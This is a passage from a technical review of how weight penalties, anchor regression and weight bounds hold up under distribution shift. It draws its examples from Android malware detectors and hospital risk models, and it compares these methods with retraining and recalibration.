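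This is consistent with the negative penalties of Patil and colleagues. A minimax guarantee covers the worst-case function in the class and ignores constant factors, whereas a negative penalty relies on a favourable alignment in a particular problem. Neither analysis supports using a stronger penalty just because the covariates have shifted.

A hard limit on the norm can do much worse than a penalty. Ma and colleagues construct problems in which B grows with the training set as n^(2/3). In these problems, the error of an estimator whose norm may not exceed that of the true function never falls below a fixed level, while the error of the penalised estimator falls as n^(−2/9). A binding constraint in a convex problem corresponds to some penalty, so the constrained estimator must do worse because the limit is too small, not because it is a hard limit. As B increases, the norm of the well-tuned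 penalised estimate grows well beyond that of the true function, so a cap at the true norm rules that estimate out.

The bound on the density ratio is also a demanding assumption, since even a small increase in variance can violate it. If the training inputs are normally distributed with variance 0.9 and the test inputs with variance 1, the ratio of test to training density grows without limit as inputs become more extreme. For such cases, Ma and colleagues weight each training example by its density ratio, capped at a maximum, and keep the penalty. They prove that this method is again optimal up to logarithmic factors, but it requires knowing the ratio.

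Weighting is also necessary when the model cannot represent the true function. Della Vecchia, De Vito and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Efficiency under Covariate Shift in Kernel Ridge Regression*, cite a proof that unweighted kernel ridge regression then fails to approach the best available function for the test data, however many examples there are. Fitting a straight line to y = x² shows why. The best line has a slope of 2 for training inputs spread evenly between 0 and 2, but a slope of 3 for test inputs spread evenly between 1 and 2. A positive penalty on the slope pushes it below 2, further from 3, whereas giving weight only to the training examples between 1 and 2 produces the right line.

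Unlabelled test inputs can also help to decide which directions to shrink. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Optimal Algorithms in Linear Regression under Covariate Shift* that, for linear regression, a minimax-optimal estimate is a linear transformation of the best estimate for the training source. One can compute the transformation from the covariance matrices of the training and test inputs, which unlabelled data are enough to estimate.

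### Why the worst-case theorem recommends more shrinkage

In the worst-case equivalence of the previous section, a larger shift requires a larger penalty. That theorem moves an input but keeps its original label, so the relation between them changes. Covariate shift differs because an input that moves gets the label appropriate to its new position.

Measurement error is a realistic example of the second situation. Suppose a new hospital's instruments add independent noise of variance γ to every feature, while the patients' outcomes stay the same. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, note that the expected squared error on the new data is then

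(expected squared error on the old data) + γ‖w‖₂²

which is exactly the ridge objective with λ = γ. If the true relation is y = 3x, x has variance 1 and γ is 0.5, the best weight falls from 3 to 2. The error on the noisy data falls from 4.5 to 3, and the error on clean data rises from 0 to 1. So an L2 penalty is the right response to noisier inputs, but not in general to different patients.

### Penalising only the error that moves with the source

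Anchor regression uses a record of where each training example came from, which an ordinary weight penalty ignores. The anchor is an observed variable, such as the hospital or the year, that causes part of the variation in the training data but is not itself affected by the features or the outcome. Anchor regression splits the prediction error into the part that a linear function of the anchor can explain and the rest, and minimises

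E[(error not explained by the anchor)²] + γ·E[(error explained by the anchor)²]

With γ = 1 this is ordinary least squares. Larger values penalise weights whose errors move with the anchor. If the anchor is a set of hospitals, the objective for a finite training set has a simple form, which Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, write out. It is the total squared error plus

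(γ − 1)·Σₑ nₑ·(average error in hospital e)²

where nₑ is the number of examples from hospital e. A model that predicts too high in one hospital and too low in another pays for it, even if its errors cancel overall.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that, in a linear model, the anchor regression objective equals the largest expected squared error over a set of shifts. These shifts follow the directions in which the anchor moved the training data and are up to √γ times as strong. They can act on the features, the outcome or hidden variables, but only on those the anchor acted on in training.

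Their main example has one feature X, an outcome Y and a hidden variable H. To make it concrete, let X be the dose of a drug, H how ill a patient is, and A the hospital, equal to 1 or −1 with equal probability:

X = A + H + noise

Y = X + 2H + noise

H and both noise terms have variance 1. Sicker patients get higher doses, so the dose predicts more than it causes. The causal effect of X is 1, but least squares gives a weight of 1.67. If a new hospital shifts all doses by t instead of by 1 or −1, a weight w has the expected squared error

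(1 − w)²(t² + 1) + (3 − w)² + 1

and the anchor solution is w = (γ + 4)/(γ + 2). The table follows from these two formulas.

| Method | Weight | Error on fresh training-source data | Error at t = √5 | Error at t = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares (γ = 1) | 1.67 | 3.67 | 5.44 | 14.33 |
| Anchor regression (γ = 5) | 1.29 | 4.10 | 4.43 | 6.06 |
| Causal effect (γ → ∞) | 1.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

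Setting γ = 5 thus raises in-distribution squared error from 3.67 to 4.10, or 12 percent, and full protection against shifts in dose raises it by 36 percent. These increases would remain even with unlimited training data, unlike the error added by a badly tuned penalty. Anchor regression with γ = 5 beats least squares only if the new shift exceeds about 1.48, and the causal effect does better still beyond about 3.46. Least squares is therefore the better choice for someone who expects the next hospital to resemble the old ones.

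With this single feature, a ridge penalty of 8/9 would give the same weight of 1.29 as anchor regression. Anchor regression has an advantage when there are other features. If the outcome also includes 3Z, where Z has variance 1 and is unrelated to the hospital, the dose or the illness, anchor regression keeps the weight on Z at 3, while ridge regression shrinks it to 1.59, which adds 1.99 to the error in every hospital. Bounding only the weights of features known to drift, as some Android malware detectors do, also avoids this kind of added error.

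Anchor regression does not protect against new types of shift, and it can increase the errors they cause. In the example, the anchor never affected how ill the patients were. If a new hospital's patients are sicker by an amount t, the error rises by (3 − w)²t², which is 1.78t² for least squares, 2.94t² for anchor regression and 4t² for the causal effect. The causal effect is immune to changes in dosing but has the largest increase here, because a higher dose is the model's only clue that a patient is sicker. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (2025) analyses shifts in directions absent from the training data. If only such shifts occur, the worst-case errors of anchor regression and least squares grow at the same rate. The error grows more slowly for a predictor that puts no weight on the unseen directions, so limiting selected weights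 can still help where the anchor provides no information.

Londschien and colleagues tested anchor methods on 400,000 intensive-care patients from nine databases on three continents. They predicted lactate and creatinine levels, and whether circulatory or kidney failure was imminent. For the yes-or-no outcomes, they replaced the prediction error with the slope of the log-likelihood so that the anchor penalty could be used for classification. In the main experiments, they kept three databases out of training because their patients or measurements differed most from the rest. One came from a children's hospital in China, and another included only patients with suspected infections.

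The anchor penalty improved predictions on new databases, and the gains were largest for the most dissimilar ones. This is more encouraging than most large tests, in which, as Londschien and colleagues acknowledge, methods for unseen data sources often fail to beat simple baselines. The guarantee for linear models does not cover their tree-based version, and real hospitals differ in more than their averages. Their results also suggest that once data from some of the new hospital's patients are available, refitting the external model works better than relying on the penalty, and that with enough of these patients, a model trained only on local data makes the external data unnecessary.

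## Android malware detectors with bounded weights

Malware developers keep changing their software to avoid detection, and legitimate apps change as programmers adopt new tools. A detector trained on one year's apps therefore loses accuracy in later years. Android malware is a good test case for weight limits because some of the best-known detectors are linear, so every weight is visible, and public collections record when each app appeared.

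Research on Android malware detectors with bounded weights usually starts from Drebin, a detector that Arp and colleagues published in 2014. Drebin inspects an app's files without running the app and records which of a long list of text strings they contain. Some strings come from the manifest, the file that lists the app's components and the permissions it requests, such as sending text messages. Others come from the compiled code and include web addresses and calls to sensitive system functions. Each string is a feature that equals 1 if the app contains it and 0 if not, and a large collection of apps can produce hundreds of thousands of features. A linear support vector machine (SVM) gives the app a malware score, which is b plus the weights of the features present.

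Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, write the training problem as minimising

½‖w‖₂² + C·Σ max(0, 1 − mᵢ)

where mᵢ is the margin of training app i. Dividing by C and by the number of apps n gives the average hinge loss plus an L2 penalty of strength λ = 1/(2Cn). Drebin therefore already has an L2 penalty, but a weak one. With C = 1 and 30,000 training apps, λ is about 0.00002.

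### Testing in time order

Researchers long tested such detectors mainly on random splits of their data. Random splits put close variants of the same malware into both the training and test sets, and they let a detector learn from apps newer than the ones it has to classify. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) measured how much this overstates performance, using 116,993 benign and 12,735 malicious apps from January 2014 to December 2016. They scored detectors by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged apps that really are malware) and recall (the share of malware that the detector flags). Their version of Drebin had an F1 of 0.91 in cross-validation, which repeatedly splits the apps at random into training and test sets. When they trained it on apps from 2014 and tested it month by month on apps from 2015 and 2016, its average F1 was 0.58. An extended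 version of the study, *TESSERACT* (2024), used data up to 2018 and reports 0.85 in cross-validation and 0.47 when testing on later apps.

Pendlebury and colleagues propose three rules for realistic tests. Every training app must be older than every test app. The malware and benign apps in each test period must come from the same dates. Otherwise, a detector can separate them by, for example, functions that only newer versions of Android offer. The test data must also contain a realistic share of malware, which they estimate at about 10 percent for Android. When Drebin was trained on 90 percent malware, its F1 on later apps was 0.94 if 90 percent of those apps were malware, but 0.45 if 10 percent were.

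### From deleted features to bounded weights

The idea of protecting a classifier by spreading its weights goes back at least to Globerson and Roweis (2006). In *Nightmare at Test Time*, they trained classifiers against an adversary who can delete up to K features from each example. In a linear classifier, the worst deletion removes the K largest contributions to the margin, so spreading the weight helps, as in the earlier example of a failed sensor. Later methods spread the weights less directly. One trains many SVMs, each on a random subset of the apps and features, and averages their weights.

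Demontis and colleagues measure an attack by the number of features it changes, for which the dual norm is the largest absolute weight. Their detector, Sec-SVM, keeps the ordinary SVM objective and adds a constraint on every weight:

lower bound ≤ wⱼ ≤ upper bound

They then simulated an attacker who knows all the weights and changes the most useful features first. With the threshold set to flag 1 percent of benign apps, it took two changes to lower the plain SVM's detection rate to 60 percent and fifteen to lower Sec-SVM's that far. The largest absolute weight was about 2.5 in the plain SVM, 1 in the averaged SVMs and 0.5 in Sec-SVM. Dividing all the weights by a constant wouldn't affect the number of changes needed, so Sec-SVM's gain isn't just a result of scale.

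On unmodified apps from the same collection, Sec-SVM detected slightly less malware than the plain SVM. The averaged SVMs did best, detecting over 96 percent of the malware. Spreading the weights moderately therefore apparently did not reduce detection, although averaging many models often improves accuracy for other reasons.

The way Demontis and colleagues chose the bounds made a small cost likely. They tried nine combinations of upper and lower bounds and kept the one with the highest value of

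(detection rate without attack) + 0.01 × (average detection rate under attack)

The second term can vary by at most 0.01, so the chosen bounds could be at most one percentage point worse on unmodified validation apps than the best of the nine, however much security a tighter bound would have added. The nine did not include an SVM without bounds, and the gap between the chosen bounds and that SVM could have been larger.

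Since the splits were random, these results don't include any drift. Demontis and colleagues also tested on malware from other collections, some of which was also in the training collection. The three detectors ranked in the same order as before, so the bound gave no advantage when only the source changed. After a commercial tool rewrote the code of these samples to make it hard to read, Sec-SVM did about as well as the averaged SVMs and usually better than the plain one. The differences were modest, since every detection rate was at least 90 percent.

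### Bounding only the features that drift

Sec-SVM bounds every weight because an attacker may change any feature. Gradual drift is more predictable, since some strings were already becoming rarer or more common in malware during the training period. *Robust Machine Learning for Malware Detection over Time* (Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) uses these trends to decide which weights to bound in its classifier, SVM-CB (short for "custom bounds").

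They first trained an ordinary SVM on the 2014 apps from Pendlebury and colleagues, with 465,608 features and C = 1. For each feature, they then calculated the share of malware that contained it in each month and fitted a straight line to these shares. The measure of a feature's stability is

δⱼ = wⱼ · gⱼ

where gⱼ is the slope of the line. Added up over all features, δ is the predicted monthly change in the average malware score. A strongly negative δⱼ means that feature j is pulling malware towards the benign side.

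Malware scores fall when features with positive weights become rarer in malware or features with negative weights become more common. The string an app uses to ask for notification when the user unlocks the phone had a weight of 0.80, and the share of malware containing it fell by 2.6 percentage points a month. Its δ is −0.021, so it alone would lower the average malware score by 0.25 in a year. Google's web address counted as a sign of a benign app, with a weight of −0.44, but its share in malware rose by 4.9 points a month, which also gives a δ of −0.021. The harm depends on how fast a feature's share changes as well as on its weight. The largest weight that Angioni and colleagues list, 1.14, belongs to a string whose share fell by only 0.9 points a month, so its δ is about half as large.

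In their analysis, about 100 features accounted for most of the predicted decline. They trained a new classifier by gradient descent, clipping the weights of these features to at most 0.8 in absolute value after every step. A second version used a limit of 0.2. The other weights had no explicit bound.

In the first test month, January 2015, the ordinary SVM's recall was 76.4 percent. It fell to 28.8 percent in month 16 and recovered to 45.3 percent in month 21. The version clipped at 0.8 started at 69.4 percent, declined more slowly and reached 43.2 percent in month 22. The version clipped at 0.2 also started below 70 percent, stayed around 50 to 60 percent for most of the period and ended at 35.8 percent in month 22. Angioni and colleagues leave out the last two months because those months contain too few apps.

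They also compared the AUC over thresholds that flag up to 5 percent of benign apps. The ordinary SVM was best at first but fell below both bounded versions around month 10. The 0.2 version's curve was the flattest.

### How much of this is due to the bound

Recall alone is weak evidence, because a detector can raise it by flagging more apps. Pendlebury and colleagues raised Drebin's average recall over the two years from 0.48 to 0.61 without bounding its weights, by leaving out benign training apps until malware made up 25 percent of the training data instead of 10. Precision fell from 0.75 to 0.65, and F1 rose from 0.58 to 0.62. The AUC comparison is more convincing because it doesn't depend on the detectors' thresholds.

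A more serious problem is that a limit of 0.8 should have had little effect on the weights of the ordinary SVM. Of the twenty unstable features that Angioni and colleagues list, only two had an absolute weight above 0.8, and one of those was 0.803. Nineteen were above 0.2. The twenty values of δ add up to −0.170 a month. If all the other weights stayed the same, clipping at 0.8 would reduce this predicted decline by 2 percent, and clipping at 0.2 would reduce it by 58 percent. The other 80 features may have had larger weights, but a change this small hardly explains why the 0.8 version started seven points lower and declined so differently.

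The training procedure is a likelier explanation. The objective for SVM-CB has no L2 penalty, and training starts from zero weights and stops after 2,000 steps. At each step, a training app can change the weight of a feature it contains by at most the step size, which starts at 0.00007 and falls along a cosine curve. Over all the steps, one app can change a weight by at most about 0.07, assuming that every step uses the full training set, as the formulas suggest. In an ordinary SVM with C = 1, the limit is 1 per app. A string found in only two training apps can therefore have a weight of up to 2 in the ordinary SVM but no more than 0.14 in SVM-CB, whether or not it is one of the 100. Stopping early thus limits all weights, especially those of rare strings.

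This might produce both the lower start and the slower decline without any clipping. Smaller weights would still be helping under drift, but the result would not show that the stability measure had found the right features. Separating the effects would require training with the same procedure without clipping, and again with 100 randomly chosen features clipped. Retuning C for the ordinary SVM would make the baseline fairer. Angioni and colleagues do not report any of these experiments.

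The two bounded versions allow one fair comparison, because they differ only in how tightly their weights are clipped. The more tightly clipped version was more stable over time, which is decent evidence that clipping itself has some effect. Its lower recall in month 22 suggests that the effect may not last, though a single month is weak evidence.

### A longer test of the same method

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TIF*, applied this method to Drebin on a different data set. They trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from 2015 to June 2025. The scores below are yearly averages of an F1 that gives the malware and benign classes equal weight, so they are not comparable with the F1 scores above.

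| Test year | Ordinary Drebin | With bounded weights | Difference | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.858 | 0.824 | −0.034 | −0.034 |
| 2016 | 0.811 | 0.782 | −0.029 | −0.063 |
| 2017 | 0.750 | 0.717 | −0.033 | −0.096 |
| 2018 | 0.724 | 0.718 | −0.006 | −0.102 |
| 2019 | 0.700 | 0.726 | +0.026 | −0.076 |
| 2020 | 0.665 | 0.723 | +0.058 | −0.018 |
| 2021 | 0.645 | 0.716 | +0.071 | +0.053 |
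| 2022 | 0.616 | 0.687 | +0.071 | +0.124 |
| 2023 | 0.610 | 0.662 | +0.052 | +0.176 |
| 2024 | 0.601 | 0.645 | +0.044 | +0.220 |
| 2025 | 0.595 | 0.636 | +0.041 | +0.261 |

As before, the bounded classifier does worse at first and better later, but here it starts doing better in the fifth year instead of the tenth month. The two studies use different performance measures, require different numbers of antivirus products to flag an app before counting it as malware, and may differ in how tightly they set the bound. Zheng and colleagues included the method for comparison with their own, so they had little reason to tune it. The last rows are based on few malicious apps, with only 116 in 2025. Still, the test makes it doubtful that a bound regularly improves performance within a year.

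Zheng and colleagues criticise the assumption that features follow steady trends, since malware changes for many reasons at once. A straight line fitted to 2014 data may not hold in 2016, let alone 2025. Minnei, Manca and colleagues (2026), in *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time*, use a measure that doesn't assume trends. They count the features whose association with malware or benign apps stays the same from the training data to the next test period, and subtract the number whose association changes. In their Android data, this score had a correlation of 0.58 with F1. They use it to explain why detectors get worse over time, but not to set bounds.

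Zheng and colleagues' method trains a neural network on the same features and treats each month of 2014 as a separate data source, much as anchor regression treats hospitals. It penalises the network when its best output scale differs between months. Compared with an ordinary network, the method raised F1 from 0.859 to 0.928 in 2015 and from 0.616 to 0.654 in 2025, so protection against drift need not reduce early performance. But the method also changes how the network represents apps, and one part of this change raised the 2015 score to 0.902 without the penalty on differences between months.

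### When retraining makes the bound a net loss

The main alternative to bounding the weights is to retrain the detector on newer apps. *Trident* (2026) describes this as the predominant remedy for drift. Experts periodically label new samples, and developers retrain the detector with them. This works, but *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) identifies labelling as the main obstacle, because experts have to take each program apart by hand or run it for a long time in an isolated environment. Developers may also have lost access to some of the old data, as *SEED* (2026) assumes.

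A bound causes a net loss if developers replace the detector before the later gains offset the early losses. In the AUC comparison by Angioni and colleagues, the bounded detectors had the lower AUC until about month 10, so they would always do worse if retrained every six months. Retraining every twelve months would probably also cause a net loss, because gains would equal losses only after about 19 months if the gap between the curves changed at a constant rate. In the data of Zheng and colleagues, total gains exceed total losses only in the seventh year, and with annual retraining the first-year loss of 0.034 would recur every year. These estimates assume that each retrained detector ages like the first one.

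Some developers may retrain whenever performance drops below a minimum. A bound helps them only if that minimum is low. If they require a recall of 70 percent, both versions of SVM-CB fail in the first month, while the ordinary SVM passes. If 50 percent is enough, the version clipped at 0.2 might well last longer than the ordinary SVM. Zheng and colleagues tested such a rule with their own method, retraining whenever F1 fell below 0.90. From 2015 to 2021 it needed 38 updates, compared with 65 for an existing updating method, and each update used 100 new labels. Developers could not use this rule in practice, because measuring F1 requires labels for all the new apps.

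Retraining also needs relatively few labels to improve a detector. Pendlebury and colleagues updated Drebin every month with the 1 percent of new apps about which it was least certain. This took 709 labels over two years and raised average F1 from 0.577 to 0.708. Average F1 was 0.782 with 5 percent of new apps, or 3,589 labels, and 0.818 with all 71,988 labels. They cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 apps a day, so the 709 labels would take about nine days. Angioni and colleagues used the same apps but don't report F1, so these results can't be compared directly with those for SVM-CB.

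Minnei and colleagues found a similar pattern in newer data. They updated a linear SVM, trained on Drebin features, every quarter from January 2020 to June 2022 and measured recall at a threshold that flagged 1 percent of benign apps.

| Labels added each quarter | Average recall (percent) |
|---|---|
| None, no retraining | 74.9 |
| 1 percent, chosen at random | 72.9 |
| 1 percent, chosen by the best method | 78.6 |
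| 10 percent, chosen by the best method | 83.5 |
| All | 82.2 |

One percent is about 140 apps a quarter. The best method selects apps that would change the detector a lot and that differ from one another. Retraining on 1 percent chosen at random was worse than no retraining, so labelling a small number of apps helps only if developers choose them well. The difference in recall between never retraining and labelling everything is 7.3 points, about as much as the version of SVM-CB clipped at 0.8 lost in its first month. The two figures use different thresholds and different apps, but a bound that lowered recall by a similar amount at first would be unlikely to make up for the loss here.

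A bound is most useful when a detector has to run for years without new labels. Minnei and colleagues also tried retraining the detector on its own most confident answers instead of expert labels. Used alone, this lowered average recall in every setting they report for the SVM, to between 65.3 and 73.9 percent, because the detector was trained on its own errors. Without expert labels, a bound may therefore be preferable to automatic updates.

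However, bounding the weights cannot give weight to a string that was absent from the training data. In *Fast & Furious*, Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues (2022) argue that developers must update the features as well as the classifier. Their system checks for signs of drift as new apps arrive and, when the signs are strong enough, rebuilds both from recent apps alone. Compared with earlier approaches, it improved F1 by 22.05 percentage points on the original Drebin data and by 8.77 points on a newer collection.

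## Hospital risk models with penalised coefficients

A hospital risk model estimates the probability of an event, such as a patient developing acute kidney injury (a sudden loss of kidney function) during a hospital stay. Many of these models are logistic regressions, which compute a score b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … and treat it as the log odds of the event, log(p/(1 − p)). Medical statisticians call the weights coefficients. Because doctors use the output as a probability, dividing all the weights by a constant changes the model's predictions. The same change to an Android malware detector doesn't affect its decisions if its threshold is adjusted to match.

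Ordinary logistic regression chooses the coefficients that fit the training patients best. With few patients and many predictors, it partly fits chance patterns, and its predictions for new patients are too extreme. A penalty pulls the coefficients towards zero and the predictions towards the average risk. Besides ridge regression, developers often use the lasso and the elastic net. The lasso's L1 penalty drops some predictors by setting their coefficients to exactly zero, and the elastic net combines the ridge and lasso penalties. A simpler method, uniform shrinkage, fits an ordinary regression, multiplies every coefficient by the same factor S, usually between 0 and 1, and then re-estimates the intercept b so that the average prediction equals the event rate in the training data.

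Early simulations supported these methods for small data sets. *Review and evaluation of penalised regression methods for risk prediction* simulated patients based on a data set of 128 people with penile cancer, 25 of whom had the event of interest. Every shrinkage method gave more accurate probabilities than ordinary regression, and most also ranked patients slightly better, although ridge regression seemed to shrink the predictions too much. So a penalty can easily improve accuracy on new data from the same source.

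### Ranking patients and getting the probabilities right

Discrimination, measured by the AUC, is a model's ability to give higher risks to the patients who later have the event. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and actual frequencies. If a model predicts a 20 percent risk for each of 100 patients, about 20 of them should have the event.

A model can lose its calibration while keeping its discrimination. Suppose a model sorts patients into a high-risk and a low-risk group. In the first year, 200 of 1,000 patients have a complication, and the risk predicted for each group exactly matches its complication rate. In the second year, only 100 of 1,000 patients have a complication. In both years, the high-risk group includes 60 percent of the patients with complications and 10 percent of those without.

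| Group | Predicted risk | Actual risk, year 1 | Actual risk, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 60% | 120 of 200 (60%) | 60 of 150 (40%) |
| Low risk | 10% | 80 of 800 (10%) | 40 of 850 (4.7%) |

The AUC is 0.75 in both years. But in the second year the model predicts 175 complications instead of 100, and a hospital that treats everyone with a predicted risk above 50 percent would treat 150 patients whose actual risk is 40 percent.

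Shrinkage does not correct this overprediction. With S = 0.9 and b re-estimated on the first year's patients, the model would predict 177 complications in the second year, slightly more than without shrinkage. Since this is label shift, changing b is enough. Subtracting 0.81 from b multiplies the odds by 4/9 and corrects the predictions for both groups.

Shrinkage addresses a different error, which the calibration slope measures. The slope is the coefficient from a logistic regression fitted to the new patients, with the model's log odds as the only predictor. According to *Perioperative risk scores*, a slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means that they are too modest. If the slope is 0.8 and the intercept is zero, a patient with predicted log odds of 2 (a risk of 88 percent) should have log odds of 1.6 (83 percent). A penalty therefore helps if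 the predictors are more weakly related to the outcome in the new data, or if the original model was overfitted.

### Estimating the penalty from few patients

Developers have to use the same patients to estimate both the coefficients and how much to shrink them. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2021), in *Penalization and shrinkage methods produced unreliable clinical prediction models*, measured how uncertain the estimate of shrinkage is. One model predicted blood pressure a year ahead from seven predictors, and another predicted children's lung function from four. They drew 1,000 bootstrap samples (random samples of the patients, with replacement) from each model's data set and estimated the shrinkage factor, S, in each sample.

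| Model | Patients | Average S | Middle 95% of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure | 262 | 0.94 | 0.77 to 1.18 |
| Blood pressure | 100 | 0.82 | 0.52 to 1.27 |
| Blood pressure | 50 | 0.78 | 0.43 to 1.21 |
| Lung function | 654 | 1.00 | 0.96 to 1.04 |

With 50 patients, the plausible corrections range from cutting the coefficients by more than half to raising them by a fifth. For ten patients, these two extremes gave predicted blood pressures more than 10 mmHg apart. The range of plausible corrections is narrow for the lung model, but that model needs no shrinkage.

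An approximate formula by Van Houwelingen and Le Cessie shows why the uncertainty is greatest where shrinkage matters most:

S ≈ 1 − p/χ²

In the formula S = (χ² − p)/χ², p is the number of coefficients and χ² is the likelihood-ratio statistic, which measures how much better the model fits than one without predictors. With 20 coefficients, chance contributes about 20 to χ². If real relations contribute another 20, χ² averages 40 with a standard deviation of about 11, and values one standard deviation below and above that average give an S of 0.31 and 0.61. Ten times as many patients would raise the real contribution to 200, and the corresponding values of S would be 0.90 and 0.92.

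Riley and colleagues also ran a simulation with 20 predictors, 15 of them noise. They generated 500 data sets at each of ten sizes, from 100 to 1,000 patients, half of whom had the event. They fitted each data set with ordinary logistic regression, two versions of uniform shrinkage, ridge regression, the lasso and the elastic net, then tested the resulting models on 5,000 new patients. At the smallest sizes, the calibration slopes of some methods ranged from about 0 to 5. With large data sets, the penalised models' slopes averaged close to 1 and ranged from roughly 0.8 to 1.2.

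Riley and colleagues chose the penalties by five-fold cross-validation, which tests each candidate strength on one fifth of the data at a time, or 20 patients in a sample of 100. Because the fifths all come from the same sample, predictors that happen to look too strong in the whole sample tend to look too strong in the held-out fifths as well. Cross-validation then tends to select a weak penalty when the model needs a strong one. Repeating the cross-validation on 200 bootstrap samples and taking the median strength made the ridge penalty less variable.

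Penalised models still did better on average, so these results are no reason to prefer ordinary regression. But a developer has only one data set, and that one may give a bad penalty even if penalisation helps on average across 500. Riley and colleagues say their results agree with a 2020 simulation study by Van Calster and colleagues, *Regression shrinkage methods for clinical prediction models do not guarantee improved performance*. According to *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models* (2025), uniform shrinkage improves the average slope but makes the slope more variable, so the probability of getting an acceptably calibrated model does not necessarily rise.

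Part of the problem may be how developers usually set the penalty. In *Alternatives to default shrinkage methods can improve prediction accuracy, calibration, and coverage*, van de Wiel, Leday and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the criticism of shrinkage to the use of a single cross-validated penalty and argue that readily available alternatives can do better. A penalty can also shrink coefficients too much. In *Shrinkage invalidates the Hosmer-Lemeshow test* (2026), a ridge model for diagnosing glaucoma had a calibration slope of 2.43 on its own training patients, meaning its predictions were far too close to the average. The study recommends recalibrating such a model before any clinical use.

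Riley and colleagues drew the new patients from the same source as the training patients, so their simulation covers overfitting but not distribution shift. A penalty that suits the original hospital may not suit another.

### Ten years in US veterans' hospitals

Calibration drift is the gradual loss of calibration as patients and medical practice change. Davis and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, studied it in US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals. They used common regression and machine-learning methods to build seven models of hospital-acquired kidney injury from 2003 admissions, then tested each on the following nine years.

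All seven models maintained their discrimination but overpredicted risk. The overprediction grew over time in the regression models and stayed small and stable in the machine-learning models. The growth was strongly linked to changes in the rate of kidney injury. This is the same problem as in the two-group example, and shrinking coefficients cannot solve it. The relations between predictors and kidney injury also changed, and these changes coincided with differences in how the methods drifted.

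Ridge regression did better when the outcome was death. *Calibration Drift Among Regression and Machine Learning Models for Hospital Mortality* (2018) compared seven methods for predicting death within 30 days, trained on 2006 admissions to the same hospital system and tested on admissions from 2007 to 2013. Discrimination again changed little, but only the neural network's calibration remained stable. The calibration of ridge regression and the random forest (an average of many decision trees) drifted less than that of the other regression models. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, a thesis covering both outcomes, reports that the ridge and random forest models drifted similarly for mortality.

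The ridge model's result is encouraging evidence for a weight penalty, because the shift was real and the model did better without data from later years. The drift in the mortality models was linked to a changing mix of patients, not to changes in the death rate or in how the predictors related to death. This is close to covariate shift, for which ridge theory gives no general reason to expect a stronger penalty to help.

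However, ridge regression did better on only one of the two outcomes, and the study compared complete methods, so it does not isolate the effect of the penalty. A national cohort should also be large enough to leave little overfitting for a penalty to correct, so it is unclear why ridge regression did better. A cleaner test would fit the same regression at several penalty strengths, including zero, and track each version's performance over the same years.

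### What kind of miscalibration appears in newer data

Shrinkage can only help with a shift that makes predictions too extreme, so the calibration slope in new data helps show how much a penalty could help. In several recent studies, the slope was fine but the average prediction was wrong. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* analysed a registry of intensive-care patients in Silesia, Poland, from 2010 to 2020. Of 37 adjusted associations between patient characteristics and death, 15 differed significantly between the earlier and later periods. The model's discrimination still held up in the later period and its slopes stayed near 1, apparently because the changes partly cancelled out. However, its intercept moved, and it overpredicted deaths in part of the later data.

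*Predicting Mortality After Percutaneous Coronary Intervention in a Multiethnic Southeast Asian Population* reports a similar pattern for a procedure that opens narrowed heart arteries. Deaths were less common among later patients, and several models mildly overpredicted their risk. The calibration slopes for logistic regression remained close to 1, so more shrinkage would have made them worse.

Larger errors in the slope occur when a model moves to another hospital. A random forest in *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* predicted which thyroid cancers would resist radioactive iodine. At an outside centre, its AUC was close to 0.90, but its calibration slope was 0.304 and only 61 percent of the predicted number of events occurred. Correcting that slope would have required shrinking the log odds by about 70 percent. Cross-validation on the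 original patients would have been very unlikely to lead to so much shrinkage, because it measures overfitting to their data, not differences between hospitals.

*Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) compared six groups of surgical patients from academic hospitals and found that calibration in a new group got worse as its patients and outcomes differed more from those in the training data. A model that works well at one outside hospital therefore may not work well at another. These studies show how whole models behave under a shift, but they do not isolate the effect of a penalty.

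### Recalibration as the alternative

Recalibration leaves the model's coefficients alone and adjusts its output with outcomes from the new hospital or year:

new log odds = a + b × (old log odds)

In this formula, a corrects the average prediction and b corrects the spread. As long as b is positive, the ranking of patients stays the same.

Uniform shrinkage is the same operation, with S in place of b. Shrinkage estimates the factor from the old patients, while recalibration estimates it from the new ones, who are the better guide after a shift. Recalibration also sets a, which a penalty on the coefficients cannot do. It needs outcomes from new patients, but often not many. In the two-group example, 100 patients from the second year, about ten of them with complications, would be enough to estimate the required correction of −0.81 with a standard error of about 0.37. Estimating b as well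 takes more patients, and with too few, the estimate is as unreliable as S.

The evidence for recalibration is fairly consistent. *Systematic Review of Approaches to Preserve Machine Learning Performance* (Guo, Pfohl and colleagues, 2021) covers 15 studies of clinical models whose data changed over time. Calibration deteriorated in all 11 studies that evaluated it, whereas discrimination deteriorated in only 3 of 12. All seven studies that tried recalibration reported that it reduced the damage to calibration. Refitting the whole model improved calibration in five studies, but often by no more than recalibration did.

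A model may need recalibrating more than once. *Emerging algorithmic bias* followed three models of surgical outcomes from 2014 to 2023 and recalibrated each one when monitoring indicated a need. The mortality model needed two recalibrations, the pneumonia model four and the readmission model six. The updates stabilised calibration for the mortality and pneumonia models but did not restore their accuracy. For the readmission model, they restored both calibration and accuracy. Monitoring has to measure calibration directly, because *Validation is not enough* found that calibration deteriorated earlier and further than the AUC after deployment.

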